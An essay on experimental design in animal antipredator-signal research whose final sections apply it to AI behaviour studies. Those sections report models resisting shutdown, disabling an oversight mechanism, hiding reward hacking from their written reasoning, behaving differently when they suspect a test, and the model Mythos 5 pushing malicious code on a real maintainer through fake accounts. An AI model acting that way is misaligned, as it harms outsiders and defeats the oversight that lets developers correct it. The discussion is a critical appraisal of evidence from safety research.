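Many lizards wave, wag or curl their tails when a predator threatens them, and biologists have argued for over two decades about why. One explanation is pursuit deterrence, in which the signal convinces the predator that an attack would fail. Perception advertisement and quality advertisement are forms of this. The other explanation is deflection, in which the moving tail attracts the predator's bite. Many lizards can shed their tails, so a bite there does much less harm. *Tail autotomy works as a pre‐capture defense by deflecting attacks* describes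 an experiment in which kingsnakes ate every young skink they bit on the body, while every skink bitten on the tail escaped.

*Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses*, a review by Yuqian Huang and Tim Caro, compares ten studies of tail displays. In the three that supported pursuit deterrence, a person walked slowly and directly towards lizards in the field. In most of those that supported deflection, researchers put lizards in an arena with a real snake.

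If a person approaches a lizard but never strikes, the test can't show whether tail-waving deflects bites. The observer can record only whether the lizard waves its tail and how far away the person is. The lizards waved at intermediate distances, as we would expect if they were signalling to a predator that they could still escape in time.

Testing in an arena favours the deflection explanation, because a snake shut in with a lizard can't leave to look for easier prey, and a signal that would normally send it away has little chance to work. The observer mostly learns where the bites land. If tail-waving both deters and deflects predators, studies will tend to find whichever effect their method can detect, and counting the studies on each side will mainly show how many teams chose each method.

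Telemeco, Baird and Shine (2011), in *Tail waving in a lizard (Bassiana duperreyi) functions to deflect attacks*, prompted hatchling skinks with a paintbrush rather than a person's approach or a snake. They found that slow hatchlings waved their tails more than fast ones. This is good evidence against quality advertisement, which predicts the opposite. The result is less informative about perception advertisement, which doesn't depend on speed and would come too late against a predator already touching the lizard.

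Telemeco and colleagues also suggest that deflection came first and that deterrence evolved later in some lizards. Deflection has support in all four lizard families they compared, but deterrence has support in only two. However, this pattern could arise if researchers had rarely tested the other two families in a way that could reveal deterrence.

### People as stand-in predators

Researchers still use slow approaches. In *What do foot shakes of grass lizards Takydromus tachydromoides inform predators?*, Kubo and Mori (2026) studied a Japanese lizard that shakes its front feet. Kubo approached lizards 151 times at 10 metres a minute, a slow pace that makes displays more likely. Forty-three lizards shook their feet, none when he was closer than 1.28 metres. Larger and warmer lizards shook their feet more often. Because size and warmth also make this species faster, Kubo and Mori favour the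 quality advertisement explanation.

But warm lizards may just move more in general. The approaches also couldn't show whether a snake or a bird would leave a foot-shaking lizard alone.

A person may also be a better stand-in for a predator when testing some species than others. *Consistency in the flight and visual orientation distances of habituated chacma baboons* suggests that having a person approach the animal may be most suitable where people hunt the species. *WildDrone*, a review of wildlife monitoring, describes growing evidence that many species fear people more than they fear their natural predators. An animal might therefore respond more strongly to a person than to a fox, or in a different way.

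Tests in which people do the attacking can favour deflection instead. Murali and Kodandaramaiah (2016), in *Deceived by stripes*, had people attack virtual prey on a touchscreen. Stripes on the front half of the prey shifted attacks towards the back. This set-up can test where attacks land but not whether they are deterred, because someone whose task is to hit a target has no reason to give up.

### Seven explanations for a rabbit's white tail

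For *The Adaptive Significance of Tail‐Flagging*, Huang, Reuben Sparke and Caro used several kinds of threat to find out why European rabbits raise their white tails. Between April and November 2023, they recorded 2,169 escapes at eight sites around Bristol. In 1,873 of them, people walked towards a rabbit until it fled. In others, they pulled a trolley towards rabbits. The trolley was either empty or carried a stuffed fox, marten or rabbit. They also watched eight attacks by wild buzzards, involving 27 rabbits.

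The researchers divided each encounter into four stages: before the rabbit noticed the threat, after it noticed but before it fled, during its flight, and after it stopped. They assigned each of seven explanations to the stage or stages where it should apply. Two are new here. In vigilance advertisement, an animal signals that it is alert to any predator that may be hiding nearby. In flash behaviour, a fleeing animal shows a bright patch and then hides it, so that the predator searches for something conspicuous and overlooks the camouflaged animal. The table gives one main prediction for each explanation.

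| Explanation | Stage | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance advertisement | Before noticing | Alert rabbits flag more | 6.1% of alert rabbits flagged, 11.1% of others |
| Perception advertisement | Before flight | More flagging at the fox than the marten | 4 of 25 flagged at the fox, 2 of 31 at the marten |
| Quality advertisement | During flight | Flagging rabbits run faster | 4.40 against 3.16 metres a second, with people |
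| Alarm | Before or during flight | Adults near young flag more | 22% against 7% before flight, with people |
| Group cohesion | During flight | Rabbits running alone don't flag | 83.6% of them flagged |
| Confusion | During flight | Groups flee together, mostly flagging | 87.9% of rabbits fled alone |
| Flash behaviour | After flight | Rabbits lower their tails | 295 of 373 did |

Huang and colleagues concluded that flagging before flight is an alarm signal and that flagging during flight may advertise quality. They thought it might also confuse predators where rabbits are crowded. They left the flash behaviour explanation undecided and rejected the other three "categorically".

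The case against group cohesion is strong, because most rabbits running alone still flagged. Flagging could be automatic even in a lone rabbit, as stotting could be in a lone gazelle, but rabbits were also no more likely to flag when their whole group fled together. The evidence against vigilance advertisement is reasonable too, since the difference was the opposite of what that hypothesis predicts.

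The evidence against perception advertisement is much weaker. The rates were 16 per cent for the fox and 6 per cent for the marten, a difference in the predicted direction. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from 7 percentage points in the opposite direction to 26 points in the predicted one. The published statistics don't settle the matter either, because the coefficient is about 2.5 times its standard error, which would normally give a *p*-value near 0.01, but the paper reports one above 0.1.

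The marten was also a poor comparison. The team chose it to represent coursing predators, but martens also stalk their prey. Martens don't live at these sites, and the stuffed one's head faced backwards. Rabbits fled from it at about the same distance as from the empty trolley, so they may not have thought it was a predator.

*Social environment predicts alarm calling in Eurasian magpies* describes a clearer test of whether a signal is meant to deter predators. If magpies call to tell an ambush predator that they have seen it, they should call even when alone, and more often at a predator than at a harmless control. Lone magpies rarely called at either, so neither comparison supported deterrence, although both could have.

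The evidence that rabbits flag to advertise their quality is also limited. The difference in speed appeared only when people approached, though the samples for the other threats were small. Rabbits severely ill with myxomatosis had about a tenth of the odds of flagging that healthy rabbits had. But there were only nine sick rabbits, and they didn't run detectably slower than healthy ones, although the prediction had assumed they would. The disease swells the eyes shut, so these rabbits may not have seen the threat. Huang and colleagues suggest that flagging might advertise good perception as well as speed, but they proposed this after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

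The alarm explanation did better. Thirty-eight per cent of adults near young flagged before fleeing from the stuffed fox, compared with 10 per cent of other adults. No adult flagged at the empty trolley. But the team had to assume that any young rabbit within 10 metres of an adult was its offspring.

### Several functions or several weak tests?

A white tail could easily serve more than one function. In *Why Do Curly Tail Lizards (Genus Leiocephalus) Curl Their Tails?*, Kircher and Johnson (2017) point out that one display can be used in encounters with mates, rivals and predators, which makes it hard to interpret. The rabbits usually flagged their tails during flight but seldom before it, so it makes sense to explain the two behaviors separately.

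Dividing an encounter into stages makes the predictions more precise, but explanations for different stages can all be true. Evidence that rabbits warn their young before they flee doesn't show that they aren't advertising their speed a few seconds later. Researchers can therefore accept each explanation on the basis of its own test, and they will accept more of them if the tests are weak.

The number of tests matters here, as it did with the stotting data. The paper lists 17 predictions and checks several of them against more than one kind of threat. With 17 independent tests and no real effects, at least one would reach significance by chance about 58 per cent of the time. This makes the marginal results less convincing, but it doesn't explain away the stronger ones, such as the threefold difference between adults with and without young.

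The best evidence for two functions would be a factor that affects flagging at only one stage. If flagging before flight is an alarm and flagging during flight isn't, nearby young should affect only the first. Huang and colleagues found that when people approached, the odds of an adult flagging as it ran were about 2.6 times as high if young were nearby, although they say in their discussion that young made no difference during flight. The number of young fleeing with the adults made no detectable difference, and neither did the presence of young when the threat wasn't a person. The division between the two functions is therefore less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests.

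A simpler explanation could account for many of the positive results. Rabbits might raise their tails when they are frightened, without this affecting any other animal. Frightened rabbits would run faster, and a mother might be more frightened when her young were nearby. Rabbits would also flag more when they had less cover, as they did, and those that could barely see would flag less. The team ruled out flagging as a mechanical result of running, because rabbits can run fast and far with their tails down, but the seven explanations tested did not include flagging as a by-product of fear.

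One result does count against the fear explanation. Fleeing rabbits were most likely to flag at an intermediate distance from a burrow or bush, whereas fear should be greatest when they are furthest from safety. Quality advertisement explains this better, because a rabbit next to its burrow doesn't need to deter a chase and one far from safety may not be able to escape one.

### What rattlesnakes do when a squirrel flags its tail

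None of the rabbit results shows whether flagging changes what a predator does. California ground squirrels wave their tails from side to side at rattlesnakes, often from within striking distance. For *Ground squirrel tail-flag displays alter both predatory strike and ambush site selection*, Barbour and Clark (2012) put radio transmitters in wild rattlesnakes, then filmed them as they lay in ambush.

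Among 29 squirrels recorded within 31 centimetres of a snake, the snakes struck at 13 of the 14 that didn't flag, but at only 5 of the 15 that did. Beyond about 13 centimetres, a flagging squirrel had less than an even chance of drawing a strike, while one that wasn't flagging was likely to draw one at any distance within range.

If flagging deters snakes, they should strike less often in this set-up, and if it confuses them, their strikes should be less accurate. The snakes struck less often at flagging squirrels, and nearly all of their strikes were well aimed whether or not the squirrel flagged. But they struck at flagging squirrels only from close range, where aiming is easy, so the confusion explanation hasn't been tested fairly.

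The snakes had good reason to hold back. All five flagging squirrels they struck at tried to dodge, compared with 5 of 12 that weren't flagging. Barbour and Clark think that flagging advertises readiness to dodge, even when the squirrel isn't sure where the snake is. *The fear of unseen predators* (Putman and Clark, 2015) supports this with an experiment in which squirrels that flagged when no snake was present were better at evading surprise attacks. The vigilance advertisement hypothesis, which failed its test in rabbits, therefore has good support in ground squirrels.

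Flagging may also spoil the snake's hunting by warning other squirrels. After each encounter with a flagging adult, a snake was about 1.6 times as likely to abandon its ambush site. Barbour and Clark found no significant effect for pups and suggest that squirrels respond less to pups' warnings. But the estimate for pups was higher, at 2.4, and because it was based on only 12 encounters, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.8 to 7.6, so these results don't show that adults and pups differ.

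However, the squirrels decided for themselves whether to flag. Those that did usually also faced the snake in a stretched-out posture, and the snakes could have been responding to that. To test the parts of the display separately, researchers needed a squirrel they could control.

In *Study of Squirrel–Rattlesnake Interaction in Laboratory and Natural Settings*, Joshi, Johnson and colleagues (2011) describe a robotic squirrel, made by fitting a stuffed squirrel with a motor to wave its tail and separate heaters for its body and tail. Live squirrels warm their tails when they wave them at rattlesnakes, which can sense infrared radiation, but not when they wave them at gopher snakes, which can't. The researchers could switch off the robot's tail heater, whereas they had no way to stop a live squirrel from warming its tail.

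Researchers tested 14 rattlesnakes that had learned to find food in an artificial burrow. A robot stood near the burrow and waved its tail, which was either heated or unheated. When the tail was heated, the snakes spent more time facing the robot and more time poised to strike. They coiled defensively and rattled only when the tail was heated. Because everything else about the robot stayed the same, the heat must have caused the difference.

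This is the kind of evidence that stotting research lacks, but it concerns only part of the display. The robot waved its tail in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't show what the waving itself does. A robot that sometimes kept its tail still would test that. Joshi and colleagues also built a portable version, partly to test whether repeated flagging causes wild snakes to leave. Their first field trials involved too few snakes for statistical analysis.

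### Comparing species without counting relatives twice

Comparing species doesn't require stand-in predators, because it relies on the real predators each species has faced over many generations. It can also show whether a trait has evolved repeatedly under the same conditions. But counting close relatives as independent cases can make a coincidence look like strong evidence. De Framond and colleagues avoided this mistake in their study of the broken-wing display.

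Of 20 hypothetical species, ten live in groups and have white tails, while the other ten are solitary and have dark tails. If each species had acquired its tail colour independently, the chance of the ten white tails matching the ten social species exactly would be about 1 in 185,000. But if the social species all inherited both traits from one ancestor, each trait evolved only once. A family tree of 20 species has 38 branches, so if the white tail was equally likely to arise on any of them, the chance of it arising on the same branch as group living is 1 in 38. Anything else that changed on that branch, such as diet or habitat, would fit the pattern just as well.

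Caro first compared his 200 species of hoofed mammals as if they were independent. He then used a test that counts evolutionary changes rather than species, to check whether a behaviour had appeared on branches with a particular trait, such as group living, more often than expected by chance. Several behaviours still seemed to have more than one function. Snorting, for instance, appeared both to warn other animals and to deter predators.

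Huang and colleagues compared the tails of 91 species of rabbits, hares and pikas. Nobody knows the exact family tree, so they repeated their analysis on 100 plausible ones. Species that live in larger groups were more likely to have white tails (*p* = 0.042), which they took as support for the alarm explanation.

This result doesn't distinguish alarm from group cohesion or confusion, because all three predict that white tails should be more common in social species. Half of the 62 solitary species also had white tails, so warning companions can't be the whole explanation. The comparison also used tail colour, not whether the animal raises its tail. Habitat might also matter, since Caro found that group-living hoofed mammals tend to live in the open, where a predator can also see a white tail more easily. Correcting for ancestry removes one source of false associations, but it can't separate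 the effects of two traits that have repeatedly evolved together.

Researchers can combine a comparison with an experiment. *The multimodal display of rattlesnakes is a deterring signal* reports that animals of many species showed more fear of an artificial rattlesnake when it rattled than when it didn't. Species that live alongside rattlesnakes reacted more strongly than species that don't. The experiment can show that the rattle causes fear. The comparison suggests that a history with rattlesnakes makes the fear stronger, but it can't by itself show whether the animals inherited that response or learned it.

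## Using the same methods on trained AI systems

Some researchers have begun to study AI systems much as ethologists study animals. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed a new field that would observe machines and experiment on them in the settings where they operate. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine (2019) that he had wondered why only computer scientists were studying AI algorithms. His 22 co-authors on the paper included sociologists, economists and evolutionary biologists.

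The 2019 paper "Machine behaviour" adapts Tinbergen's four questions about animal behaviour to machines. A machine's behaviour has a mechanism, and it develops as engineers build and train the machine. The behaviour also affects how common machines of that kind become, and it has a history because engineers reuse older designs.

Within a single system, the closest thing to natural selection is reward. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well they turn out. Training makes actions that earn more reward more likely. The result is a policy, the learned rule by which the system turns what it observes into actions. In one simple version, an action with probability *p* and average reward *r* changes in probability each round by

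Δ*p* = *αp*(*r* − *r̄*),

where *r̄* is the average reward over all actions and *α* sets the speed of learning. If *p* is instead the share of a population that has some inherited trait, and *r* is that trait's fitness, the same equation describes a simple form of natural selection, with *α* equal to 1/*r̄*. A trained policy can therefore have a free-floating rationale, because an action can become common by earning reward even if nothing in the system represents why it does.

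Reward doesn't explain everything a trained system does. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and some of their behaviour may be a by-product of that.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents became good at reaching the coin and appeared to be pursuing it.

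But an agent that just ran to the end of these levels would have earned the same reward, so training favors neither policy. Watching the agent on more of the same levels can't show which one it has learned. Barash's bluebird experiment had a similar flaw, because the stage of breeding and the number of meetings with the stuffed male always changed together.

Langosco and colleagues separated the two explanations by putting the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The researchers counted these cases separately from those in which the agent died or got stuck, since a clumsy agent could miss a coin it was seeking. They called the result goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

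A follow-up shows why the test also needed a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels where the coin had been moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. An agent crossing the level often runs into the coin on the way, so it can get the coin without seeking it. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could just mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When it missed the coin, it carried on to the right. Langosco and colleagues' agents also missed the coin less often than their baseline, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

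The researchers could then rerun the selection under different conditions, which no biologist can do with cuckoos. Suppose that the coin lies away from the end of the level in a proportion *m* of the training levels, and that an agent running to the end picks it up by luck in 55 per cent of those. An agent that always finds the coin then earns 0.45*m* more reward per level, an advantage that grows from zero as *m* increases. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different values of *m*, and those trained with higher values were more likely to go for the coin.

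*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a harder test, in which agents were trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level. They then found coins anywhere in the level, including places where they had never met one, which memorised positions can't explain.

Moving the coin doesn't show exactly what the original agents had learned. "Run to the end" and "go right until you hit a wall" predict the same behaviour on most levels, and telling them apart would require a wall in the middle of the level. The retrained agents' success also doesn't show that they represent the coin as a goal, since a rule such as "move towards anything that looks like a coin" would work too.

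### What ape-language research got wrong

Claims about language models often go much further than "it seeks the coin". Some researchers have reported that models can scheme, meaning that they can covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

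The ape research began with great excitement. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But she could have been signing "water" and "bird" separately, since a swan on a lake could prompt either sign, and a striking example means little unless somebody also counts the combinations that made no sense. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all of his chimpanzee Nim's sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. He also proposed a simpler explanation, that apes keep signing for things they want until somebody hands them over. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" asking for an orange, which mostly repeated "give", "eat", "me" and "orange", fits that explanation well.

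Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and the use of mental terms that the evidence doesn't justify. In one experiment they discuss, the prompt told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs". The model then learned that its developers wanted something else, and it sometimes disabled a mechanism for overseeing it. This might be scheming or obedience to a strongly worded instruction. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the wording and keep everything else the same.

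There are reasonable replies to this criticism. A computer log shows what a model did far more clearly than a trainer's notes show what a chimpanzee meant. One clear case can also establish that a model is capable of something, even if it gives little evidence of how often or why the model does it. And overlooking a dangerous tendency in an AI system could do much more harm than overestimating a chimpanzee. Summerfield and colleagues accept part of this. They think early reports can be useful and the risks deserve to be taken seriously, which is why they want better experiments.

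### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave language models simple tasks and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown. They may have been giving priority to their instruction to complete the task, rather than trying to preserve themselves.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro by changing the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. The resistance vanished, and the team concluded that it had been a misguided attempt to finish what Gemini treated as its main job.

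This is good evidence against a self-preservation drive strong enough to override clear instructions, but weaker evidence against a mild one, which a clear instruction might suppress. There is also some doubt about how ambiguous the original prompt was, since a student told to hand over their pen if asked would probably not hide it to finish a quiz.

In Palisade's own tests, one clearer prompt told the model that it must allow the shutdown and that this took priority "over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still prevented the shutdown. Ambiguity therefore can't be the whole explanation for those models, even if it is for Gemini.

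Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, which answers the complaint about anecdotes. The clarity of the shutdown instruction again affected whether models obeyed it. Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, even though models are generally supposed to treat the system prompt as more authoritative than a user's message. Neither self-preservation nor ambiguity obviously predicts this effect.

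A more direct test would remove the task. A model that resists only to finish its work should stop resisting once the work is done, whereas a model protecting itself should continue. The proposed plover experiment, in which the person walks away from the nest, similarly removes one possible reason for the behaviour and leaves the other in place.

### A model's account of its own reasons

DeepMind's team also based its conclusion on what Gemini wrote while working through the problem. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives researchers a kind of evidence they can't get from plovers. It would be very useful if this reasoning revealed why the models did things.

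However, a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers added a hint about the answer to a question. The hint often made models change their answers, but their reasoning acknowledged it only 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning reward through a shortcut that the designers didn't intend. The run was small and not part of any released model. According to the Gemini safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning,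 but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of hacks had also risen by 26 per cent, from 100 to 126, the model would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end. Anyone relying on its written reasoning would therefore have thought hacking had fallen by a tenth.

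Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Comparing the runs gives much better evidence that the penalty caused the decline than the decline alone does, since that might have happened in any long training run. The result also makes sense as selection, because a penalty on visible talk of hacking favours hacking without mentioning it, just as hosts that throw out odd-looking eggs favour cuckoos whose eggs match.

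Changing the prompt therefore gave DeepMind stronger evidence about shutdown than Gemini's explanation of itself did. The team would have learned something from the change even if Gemini had written no reasoning.

### An incident replayed with the facts corrected

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing whether AI models could break into a simulated computer network when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

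Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have attacked because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise. Or it might have attacked even if it had known the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue its task, inserting as many as 16 clarifications that indicated the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. A simulator with no internet access responded to the model's actions. If a mistake about the maintainer had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

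The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing, and by that measure Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. Yet when they questioned it separately, it needed only about four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. The clarifications didn't have the large effect that the first explanation predicts, though 25 replays are too few to rule out a small one. A model that stopped one time in ten would still continue in all 25 about 7 per cent of the time.

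The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the instruction didn't always work, though they note that such limits would often appear in the system or user prompt instead of a summary. The direct instruction changed the model's behaviour far more than facts about who would suffer did. DeepMind's result with Gemini was similar in this respect.

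The model may not have "known" that its target was real when it attacked, because its answer to a separate question may not reflect whatever guides it during a long task. Other models' answers also depended on the wording. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked despite answering yes when asked whether the attack would harm a real person, but only three showed a clear gap between answer and action when asked whether the maintainer was real. As the replays went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, so the corrections may not have lasted.

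Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 used a form of motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone should also have produced some errors that pointed to a real one. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although the year was 2026.

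Summerfield and colleagues warn about words like "motivated", but the explanation doesn't need a motive. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that let a model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning was sound. That would be a free-floating rationale for bad arguments. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic could test the explanation by repeating part of the training with a reward that doesn't favour finishing the task regardless of how it's done, then running the same replays.

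### When the subject recognises the test

Palmer and Packer worried that impala might not have taken their plywood predators for hunting animals. An impala that recognises a plywood predator as fake will probably ignore it. A language model has learned from a great deal of text, some of it about how people test AI systems, so it may recognise a test. It may then attack more freely if it concludes that its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt, or behave unusually well if it concludes that the researchers are checking its conduct.

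Järviniemi and colleagues encountered both problems when they ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, but in 89 per cent of its runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its rate in a real setting could be quite different. However, its instructions put the attacks out of scope even in a simulation.

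Anthropic's newer models did much better, at 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Better training could explain this, but these models were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Training and suspicion changed together from one model to the next, so the falling rate doesn't show which was responsible. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause.

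Comparing only runs in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test would again rely on its written reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 per cent of its runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the challenge was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers. If it didn't, the model suspected a test in many of the runs where it showed no sign of doing so.
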